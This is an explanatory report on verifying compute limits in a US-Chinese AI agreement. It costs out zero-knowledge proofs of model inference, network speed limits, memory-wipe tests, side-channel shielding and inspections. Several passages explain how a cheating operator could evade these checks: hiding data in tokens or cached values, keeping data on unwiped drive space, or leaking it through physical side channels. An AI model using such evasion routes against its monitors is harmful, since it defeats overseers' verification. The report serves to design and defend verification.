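This estimate comes from an analysis that an AI research tool produced for Lucid, and nobody has built or attacked the system yet. The penalty could fall to a factor of about 25 if the prover can choose which pods connect to which routers. The limits don't prevent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other training that fits inside one pod. Lucid accepts that taps with recomputation could give stronger guarantees, and presents traffic limits as something governments could install while the rest is still being developed.

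### Proving the result without revealing the work

A zero-knowledge proof would let the verifier check the prover's claim without a sealed room. The prover's computers turn the declared computation into a very long list of equations. They then prove that the prover knows a set of numbers that satisfies all the equations, without revealing the numbers. In symbols, the prover shows that it knows a secret w for which:

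C(x, w) = y

C is the computation, x is the public input, y is the public output, and w is everything the prover keeps secret, such as the model's weights. In an agreement, x and y could be hashes from the taps, and w would include the messages themselves.

The drawback is how much computing the proof takes. zkLLM took 803 seconds on one A100 GPU to prove a single forward pass of a 13-billion-weight Llama model over 2,048 tokens. An A100 can do about 312 trillion operations a second, so the forward pass itself takes at least 0.17 seconds, and the proof took up to 4,700 times as long.

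Proving every request this way would be impossible, but proving a random sample is manageable. One GPU can produce about 108 proofs a day, and the more proofs the verifier has, the smaller the violating share it can rule out. The table follows Cankaya's calculation for a fleet of 200,000 GPUs, which assumes that every proof in a day succeeds and uses 95 percent confidence.

| GPUs making proofs | Share of fleet | Share ruled out, 13 billion weights | Share ruled out, model 100 times as large |
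|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005% | above 0.28% | above 2.7% |
| 100 | 0.05% | above 0.028% | above 0.28% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | above 0.0028% | above 0.028% |
| 10,000 | 5% | above 0.0003% | above 0.0028% |

With the smaller model, 100 GPUs costing about $4.7 million would be enough to rule out a violating share above 0.028 percent each day.

The last column is much less certain because it assumes that a proof for a model 100 times as large takes only ten times as long. This fits zkLLM's measurements, but those cover only models with up to 13 billion weights. If proof time grew in proportion to model size, each proof would take one GPU about 22 hours, and 100 GPUs could rule out only shares above 2.7 percent.

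Longer requests also take longer to prove. An average request of 6,000 tokens is about three times as long as the one zkLLM proved. If proving time grows in proportion to length, 100 GPUs could rule out shares above 0.08 percent for the smaller model. Chips newer than the A100 should be faster, which would offset some of the added time.

#### Whole numbers and rounding

Proof systems work with whole numbers, whereas AI chips work with rounded decimals. Converting a model to whole numbers makes proofs cheaper because there is a shortcut for checking matrix multiplication. To check that A × B = C, the verifier can choose a random list of numbers, r, and test whether:

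A × (B × r) = C × r

For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, this takes about 300 million multiplications instead of a trillion. If C is wrong, the test will almost certainly detect it. But rounding can make the two sides differ even when the prover is honest, so the test needs exact arithmetic.

A participant in an online discussion of *AI 2040: Plan A*, who claims no expertise in the field, tested several small models and found that the converted versions predict text almost as well as the originals but sometimes rank a different token first. If the verifier had to allow for these differences, a prover could hide about 0.3 bits in each token, more than three times the limit Rinberg and colleagues achieved with approximate replay. Proving the chip's exact rounding would remove the differences, but it took about ten times as long in the same tests.

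Most systems also require the prover to reveal the model's structure, such as the number of layers, which companies may regard as secret. One method hides the structure of image-recognition networks but still reveals their approximate size.

#### Does each proof have to cover the whole conversation?

The same participant found that proving one token, with exact rounding, took more than a million times as long as computing it. A data center that set aside 0.1 percent of its computing for proofs could still prove one token in a billion. A site like Colossus 1 generates about 26 trillion tokens a day, so it could prove 26,000 of them. On average, a cheating prover could send about a billion false tokens, carrying a few gigabytes of hidden data, before a proof exposed it.

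After speaking to specialists, one of the plan's authors replied that a proof for one token also has to cover all the text before it. For a conversation of 10,000 tokens, this would take about 10,000 times as much computing. The site could produce fewer than three proofs a day, far too few for useful statistics. The specialists apparently expect solutions soon.

The participant suggested a way around this. A model stores intermediate numbers for each token it reads so that it doesn't have to process the earlier text again. The prover could publish hashes of these numbers and prove only the latest step from them. But each step then produces new intermediate numbers as well as a token, and a cheating prover could hide data in those too. They take up about 30 kilobytes per step for Kimi K3, so a billion false steps could carry about 30 terabytes. The participant corrected the estimate from gigabytes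 to tens of terabytes, but still thought this would be tolerable.

Whether 30 terabytes is a lot depends on what the agreement forbids. It is enough for 15 copies of a 2-terabyte model, but very little for ordinary training across pods, since the links from one pod to the others can carry that much in just over a second.

zkLLM's 803 seconds already cover all 2,048 tokens of a text, so Cankaya's budget doesn't depend on the shortcut. With 100 GPUs making proofs for the 13-billion-weight model, the verifier would check one request in 1.6 million. If each answer had 600 tokens, a cheating prover could send an average of about a billion false tokens before a proof exposed it. That is a few gigabytes of hidden data, about the same as the participant's first estimate.

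#### Missing equations

A proof is reliable only if the equations behind it rule out wrong answers. Suppose a prover has to show that 17 divided by 5 is 3 with a remainder of 2. The equation 17 = 5 × 3 + 2 is correct, but so is 17 = 5 × 1 + 12. Unless another equation requires the remainder to be smaller than 5, the prover can "prove" that the answer is 1.

Programmers have made mistakes of this kind in real proof systems, and the mistakes are hard to notice because every proof still passes. Random sampling doesn't protect against them, since a prover who knows that an equation is missing can exploit the gap every time. The two governments would have to check the equations very carefully, but they can read all of them, which they can't do with the inside of a finished chip.

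#### Faster proofs

Proof systems are improving quickly. An earlier system, ZKML, needed about an hour on 128 processor cores for a model with only 81 million weights. Cankaya cites a survey of 25 open-source systems, which reports that specialized use of GPUs and other chips could make proofs 10 to 100 times as fast. If zkLLM became ten times as fast, checking the larger model in the table would take no longer than checking the smaller one does now.

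Training has been a bigger problem, because earlier proof systems covered only inference or small adjustments to finished models. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue that proofs are feasible even for the largest training runs. They propose a method intended to work with the number formats GPUs use and add less than 10 percent to the cost of training. That would be just within Cankaya's ceiling, but far above the cost of sampling inference.

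### Can small sites afford any of them?

The table compares the price of the computing hardware at a large site and a small one. The rows for proofs assume 3,000 proofs a day, each covering 2,048 tokens.

| Method | 200,000 chips | 2,000 chips | What the verifier relies on | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three racks in a sealed room | 0.1% | 10.7% | Its own cluster | Parts tested separately |
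| One rack run by the prover | 0.04% | 3.6% | Limits on data and computing | Published protocol |
| Proofs, 13 billion weights | 0.01% | 1.4% | Correct equations | Working GPU software |
| Proofs, model 100 times as large | 0.1% | 13.8% | Correct equations | Estimate |

Proofs don't automatically help small sites, because a small site needs as many checks as a large one for a given percentage. But the prover can compute the proofs anywhere, since the verifier doesn't have to watch. A company with 100 small data centers could make all its proofs in one place. If the agreement sets a single limit for all its sites, the company could also spread one sample of 3,000 requests across them.

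A small site could also spread its checks over a longer period. If it made 3,000 proofs a week instead of 3,000 a day, the hardware for the larger model would cost about 2 percent of the site's price instead of 13.8 percent, but the verifier would have to wait a week for the same assurance.

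## What do cheap devices and small samples leave unchecked?

A clean random sample is evidence only about the records it came from. A prover could pass every check and still train a forbidden model in a building the verifier doesn't know about, or on chips that would otherwise sit idle between declared jobs. Data could also leave a monitored pod by a route other than the tapped cables. Closing these gaps takes additional measures, some of which cost more than the taps.

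### Data centers that nobody has declared

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), the gateway proposal by Cankaya and colleagues, puts undeclared computing resources "fully outside of the scope". Cankaya's system overview also leaves them out.

The AI Futures Project has estimated how much of the world's AI compute would escape monitoring under its plan for a US-Chinese slowdown. The optimistic end of its 80 percent confidence range is 0.1 percent. In one branch of its scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100 equivalents at the start of 2029, or 0.25 percent of the world's roughly 200 million.

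Even the optimistic figure of 0.1 percent would leave a covert project enough chips for serious work. With today's stock of about 15 million H100 equivalents, that is 15,000 chips. At 40 percent utilization, they could perform about 4.7 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, roughly 150 times as many as it took to train GPT-3. The AI Futures Project still expects a covert project to progress slowly, because it would have far less compute than open projects and would depend on whatever research leaked to it. A critic of the plan replies that researchers may discover much more efficient training methods, which would let a hidden site do far more with the same chips. If training became ten times as efficient, 15,000 chips could do what 150,000 do now.

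Taps can't find these sites, so the verifier needs other evidence. A state could start by declaring everything it owns. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes the size and speed of computing resources among the claims that verification might cover. Inspectors could then look for chips missing from their declared locations. Shavit's estimate of 232 inspectors for 10 million chips gives an idea of the cost. At $250,000 a year each, they would cost $58 million a year, or about 0.01 percent of the price of the chips.

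Finding undeclared chips is a job for intelligence agencies. IFP recommends that US agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute without the other side's cooperation. Large sites should be easier to find because they need so much electricity. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so 500,000 of them would need 350 megawatts before cooling, while 15,000 would need only about 10 megawatts. Governments don't publish how small a data center their agencies can find, so the 0.1 percent remains an untested forecast. The percentages that designers quote for a retrofit also exclude the cost of this search, which would come out of intelligence budgets.

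How strict the other measures need to be depends partly on how much compute is hidden. If 0.1 percent of the world's compute is hidden, a measure that makes training 1,000 times slower at monitored sites leaves them with about as much training capacity as the hidden sites. Slowing training further would bring little benefit. If the measure slows training only tenfold, the monitored sites still have about 100 times the capacity of the hidden ones and remain the bigger worry.

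### Spare capacity inside a monitored pod

Hidden work could also run on declared chips, because utilization is so hard to verify that compute accounting has a wide margin of error. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests that stronger measures would have to account for more than 95 percent of computation. In a fleet of 200,000 chips, the other 5 percent equals the work of 10,000 chips.

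Cankaya thinks exact replay could narrow the margin. Once the verifier has established the batch sizes, the software and how the prover split a model across its chips, a simulation can calculate how much memory and computing power the declared work needed. The prover could also fill any remaining capacity with meaningless calculations that the verifier can check. But generating answers often uses less than half of a chip's computing power, and one reader of the AI Futures Project's plan doubted that these extra calculations could bring utilization to 99 percent without making inference more than ten times slower.

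Another approach keeps hidden work from accumulating. At regular intervals, the verifier has the prover overwrite everything in a pod's memory, then lets the prover load only approved models. An undeclared training run would lose its progress each time. The same reader asked why this was necessary if replay already accounted for everything leaving the pod. One of the plan's authors answered that it was mainly a backup in case some data escaped the taps or the replay wasn't exact.

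#### The first wiping tests

Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* reports early experiments with a method called proof of secure erasure. The verifier sends the prover a random starting number, and the prover's machine uses it to calculate enough hashes to fill its memory, each depending on earlier ones. The verifier then asks for the hashes at random locations and sets a deadline for each answer. The machine can answer in time if it has stored the hashes, but not if it has kept something else in that space, because recalculating a missing hash takes too long.

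The method therefore depends on the deadline. For a server's ordinary working memory, Amodo assumed that a question and its answer take at most 1 millisecond. The processor could compute about 40,900 hashes in that time, so Amodo arranged the values so that recalculating one would take at least 65,536 hashes.

This protection makes the wipe slow, because the machine has to calculate many values that it doesn't keep. In Amodo's first calculation, filling 130 gibibytes of memory required 4.4 billion stored values but 9.1 trillion hashes:

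time = hashes needed ÷ hashes per second = 9.1 trillion ÷ 40.9 million per second ≈ 62 hours

Dividing the memory into smaller sections and filling them in parallel greatly reduced the extra work. Amodo measured the speed on a server processor and an H200 chip, then scaled the result up to one tray of a GB200 rack. It estimates that the process would take 43 minutes for all the tray's working memory.

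The drives take far longer to fill. Amodo's 1-terabyte test drive was advertised as writing 4,000 megabytes a second, but it slowed to between 70 and 180 mebibytes a second after the first 12 gibibytes. Filling it took about an hour and 35 minutes. At that speed, filling a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of drives would take about 24 hours. Writing to several drives at once might be faster, and Amodo plans to test this.

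How much data could survive a wipe is less clear. On a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, Amodo Design overwrote more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of working memory and all of an attached drive. It expects to leave less than 1 gibibyte unwiped on larger machines by using a minimal operating system. But the reader of the AI Futures Project's plan, working from Amodo's table of memory that can't be wiped, calculated that about 110 terabytes would remain across a full rack. Most of this is spare capacity on the drives that is normally hidden from the computer. The 110 terabytes could hold 55 copies of a 2-terabyte model, so a 24-hour wipe of the drives could still miss a great deal.

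The plan's author suggested keeping drives out of the monitored racks, which would remove most of the unwiped space and cut the time to about 43 minutes. Amodo is also considering this, though data centers would have to change how they store and load models.

These times are provisional. Amodo corrected its first published results because they left out part of the security requirement. It has not yet published the time needed for the questions and answers after the memory is full, and the tests didn't cover the memory in network switches.

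The cost of a wipe is mostly lost working time. The table gives the share of a pod's time that wiping would take up.

| Length of each wipe | Every day | Every week | Every 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 minutes, without drives | 3.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 24 hours, with drives | 100% | 14.3% | 3.3% |

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes wipes every few minutes to erase newly trained weights before anyone can finish loading them onto other machines. A wipe method that takes 43 minutes cannot be run that often.

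### Limiting the speed between servers

Wipes can be less frequent if little data can enter or leave a pod between them. The network speed limits described earlier, which obstruct large-scale training but not most inference, could restrict data in this way.

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes a prototype that two researchers built under the supervision of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They connected two servers, each with two Nvidia A100 chips, and measured the traffic between them during training and inference.

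| Work | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Training two small language models | 2 to 3 GB a second |
| Answering questions in text | about 10 KB a second |
| Generating images, one request every two seconds | peaks of about 700 KB a second |
| Generating short videos | below 1 MB a second, with long pauses |
| Training with DiLoCo | peaks of 150 to 200 MB a second |

DiLoCo is a published training method in which servers work separately for hundreds of steps before exchanging updates. In the test, it reduced total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The monitor still detected the training because the occasional exchanges were far larger than anything inference produced.

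The researchers propose a limit of 1 megabyte a second. They write that this would stop the forbidden runs from finishing in a reasonable time, but they don't report a measured slowdown and mention a factor of 100 only as an example. Their traffic figures imply, roughly, that the ordinary run would need about an hour and a half to transfer its 10 terabytes at 2 gigabytes a second. The DiLoCo run would need 28 hours to transfer 100 gigabytes at 1 megabyte a second, which is about 20 times as long.

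Bandwidth limits should slow the training of larger models more, since they have more weights to exchange. Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, was trained with a similar method and heavily compressed updates. If the method worked equally well for a trillion weights, a rack limited to 10 megabytes a second would spend about 50 minutes sending updates for every five minutes of calculation, and training would take roughly ten times as long. With a limit of 1 megabyte a second, it would take about 100 times as long. But Covenant-72B's training used only 20 copies of the model, and a large data center would need thousands, so nobody knows how well the method would work at that scale.

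With a hidden share of 0.1 percent, training at the monitored sites would have to be slowed 1,000 times to reduce their useful capacity to that of the hidden sites. A slowdown of 100 times would leave them with about ten times as much. Wiping helps by interrupting the transfer of updates. At 1 byte per weight, an update to a trillion weights takes almost 12 days to transfer at 1 megabyte a second, so a weekly wipe would interrupt it. At 10 megabytes a second, the transfer takes 28 hours and a daily wipe would be needed. The pod would lose 0.4 percent of its time to weekly wipes and 3 percent to daily ones. Compressed updates would transfer faster and might require more frequent wipes.

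#### What happens to inference

All the inference tests stayed below 1 megabyte a second once the model was running. Loading the model exceeded the limit, so an agreement would need an exception for loading. The researchers suggest that the prover could first put the weights on a server the verifier trusts. That server would confirm that the weights are approved before passing them on.

The limit would also have to be higher for a real service. The researchers estimate that a rack of 72 chips, each writing 10,000 tokens a second, would send out about 1.4 megabytes a second, even at 2 bytes per token. Large services also often split one model over dozens of chips and move intermediate data between servers, which the prototype was too small to test. A data center would have to keep each copy of the model within a single monitored unit and apply the limit only at that unit's edge.

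The software took little effort, and the researchers think a company could install something similar in a couple of person-weeks with no new equipment. But they call their version "trivially spoofable" because the prover controls both the computers and the program that reports on them. It could help a company show good faith domestically, but rival states would need separate hardware to verify each other's use. At the $10,000 assumed earlier for a memory probe, one device per rack would add about 0.3 percent to the rack's price.

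Training that fits inside one unit would still be possible, as with Lucid's traffic limits. The researchers did not test reinforcement learning or methods that train only a small part of a model.

### Information that bypasses the cables

Radio waves, sound and small electrical signals can carry information past both taps and speed limits. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey by Cankaya, considers how to limit this leakage at a price owners might accept.

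The survey's target for leaks is a few kilobits a second. At 5 kilobits a second, copying a 70-billion-weight model in a compact format would take more than three years, and ordinary training across separate units would be unworkable. The same rate would carry about 150 tokens of plain text a second, enough for a handful of conversations. If all of Colossus 1's roughly 350 eight-rack units leaked this much, together they could send out 54,000 tokens a second, or about 0.02 percent of the site's declared output.

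The proposed defenses combine metal enclosures, power-line filters, sensors, deliberate interference and unannounced inspections. MIRI estimates that the parts for a unit of eight racks would cost between $35,000 and $150,000. That is 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the price of the racks at $4 million each, or 0.13 to 0.56 percent at $3.35 million each, the figure based on Colossus 1's price per chip. MIRI's cost range is wide mainly because nobody knows what power-line filters would cost if mass-produced.

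This estimate is theoretical and based on three weeks of research. Engineers have tested some of the components for other purposes, but they have not tested the whole arrangement around a working AI pod, which needs large openings for air, water, power and fiber. According to the survey, governments will probably want a prototype that specialists have tried to defeat.

Guards and inspections cost extra. The most thorough inspection is to take equipment apart in a laboratory, which may destroy it. Losing ten racks this way would cost about $33.5 million per inspection at Colossus 1's price per chip, or 0.36 percent of the site. If the prover had altered 10 percent of its racks and the laboratory never missed an alteration, inspecting ten random racks would have a 65 percent chance of detecting an altered one. If it had altered 1 percent, the chance would be less than 10 percent. Such a small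 sample would work mainly as a deterrent.

### Was it a fault or a violation?

Every added measure also produces alarms that someone has to explain. In the speed-limit prototype, an honest operator exceeded the limit just by loading a model. A late answer during a memory wipe could mean the data was missing or the network was busy.

Neither such an alarm nor a failed replay shows what caused it. Dismissing too many alarms as malfunctions weakens deterrence, but Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every software error as a treaty violation. In the draft, Cankaya leaves the escalation procedure open and asks specialists which lessons from nuclear, chemical and biological inspections would apply.

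One possible procedure would start with the cheapest steps and those that reveal the least:

1. The evaluation environment repeats the replay. This takes seconds or minutes and reveals nothing new.
2. It repeats the work on other chips and looks for the point where the results first differ. This may take hours, but the data stays in the sealed room.
3. Engineers from both sides examine the pod's settings and maintenance records. This could take days and would expose some of the prover's methods.
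4. Inspectors remove the server or rack for examination. An eight-chip server costs about $370,000, and a rack costs nine times as much.
5. The two governments discuss whatever remains unexplained.

The first or second step should resolve most accidental faults. The three false alarms a day in the earlier example add up to about 1,100 a year. If one in a thousand led to the removal of a rack, about one rack would be removed each year.

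The parties would also have to agree on how to treat a mismatch that is still unexplained at the deadline. If it counts as a violation after 30 days, an honest prover can be punished for a fault that nobody understands, whereas treating it as a malfunction would let a dishonest prover escape punishment by delaying. The verifier also has an incentive to abuse the procedure, because a false accusation might give its inspectors access to equipment they would otherwise never see. Limiting how often each side may demand the later steps would reduce this risk, but it would also restrict the investigation of real violations.

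The largest cost may come from shutting machines down during a dispute. At the lower revenue estimate of $67,000 per pod per day, switching off one pod for two days would cost $134,000, and switching off all of Colossus 1 for the same period would cost about $105 million, more than the whole 1 percent budget. An agreement could avoid much of this cost by requiring only that the pod in question be isolated and its records preserved.

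Technical evidence will not settle every case. A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan points out that people still have to decide whether an anomaly is an accounting error or a sign of a covert project. Their decision will depend partly on how much the governments trust each other at the time.

### Does the whole bill stay near 1 percent?

Cankaya sets a target for the whole retrofit but does not add up the separate measures. The four-year totals below are this report's calculations for a site like Colossus 1, with 200,000 chips and a price of $9.3 billion. They combine estimates of very different quality, so they are useful mainly for showing which items matter.

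The low case is a site that only does inference. It has taps at the edge, one speed limiter per pod, no drives in the monitored racks, a 43-minute wipe every week and five guard posts. The prover stores a month of prompts and answers as bare text, and the evaluation environment has three racks.

The high case also covers training. It includes taps on storage and between pods, a speed limiter on every rack, 20 guard posts and the destruction of ten racks a year for inspection. The prover keeps a year of answers exactly as sent and a week of samples from the links between pods. There are three evaluation clusters, each with 1 percent as many chips as the site. Wiping takes 24 hours a week. The prover also has to use software that always adds numbers in the same order, which lowers output by 20 percent, the loss reported for one version.

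| Cost over four years, as a share of the site's price | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Taps | 0.01% | 1.1% |
| Speed limiters | 0.08% | 0.3% |
| Protection against physical leakage | 0.13% | 0.6% |
| Installation and testing, assumed equal to the three rows above | 0.22% | 2.0% |
| Stored records | less than 0.01% | 1.7% |
| Evaluation environment | 0.11% | 3.0% |
| Guards | 0.11% | 0.4% |
| Racks destroyed for inspection | none | 1.4% |
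| **Equipment and staff** | **0.7%** | **10.5%** |
| Extra chips to make up for lost output | 0.4% | 46% |
| **Total** | **1.1%** | **about 56%** |

The total cost stays near 1 percent only under the low assumptions. In the high case, most of the cost comes from computing time lost to slow wipes and slow software. If the prover could keep its drives outside the racks and record batch sizes instead of changing its software, the high total would fall to about 11 percent, just above the 10 percent that Cankaya expects companies and governments to accept. Faster wiping and exact replay with ordinary software would therefore save far more money than cheaper taps.

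Pricing lost output as the cost of extra chips assumes the owner can wipe pods in turn and move their customers to spare ones. An owner without spare chips would lose sales instead. At $67,000 per pod per day, each 1 percent of lost output would cost about 8 percent of the purchase price over four years. Even the weekly 43-minute wipe would then cost about 3.5 percent, and the low total would rise to just over 4 percent.

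Neither total includes the 9.4 percent that a month of storage could cost if edge traffic were 100 times the volume of the answers. They also leave out the cost of searching for hidden sites and of any halt during a dispute. Smaller sites would pay a higher percentage for guards and evaluation.
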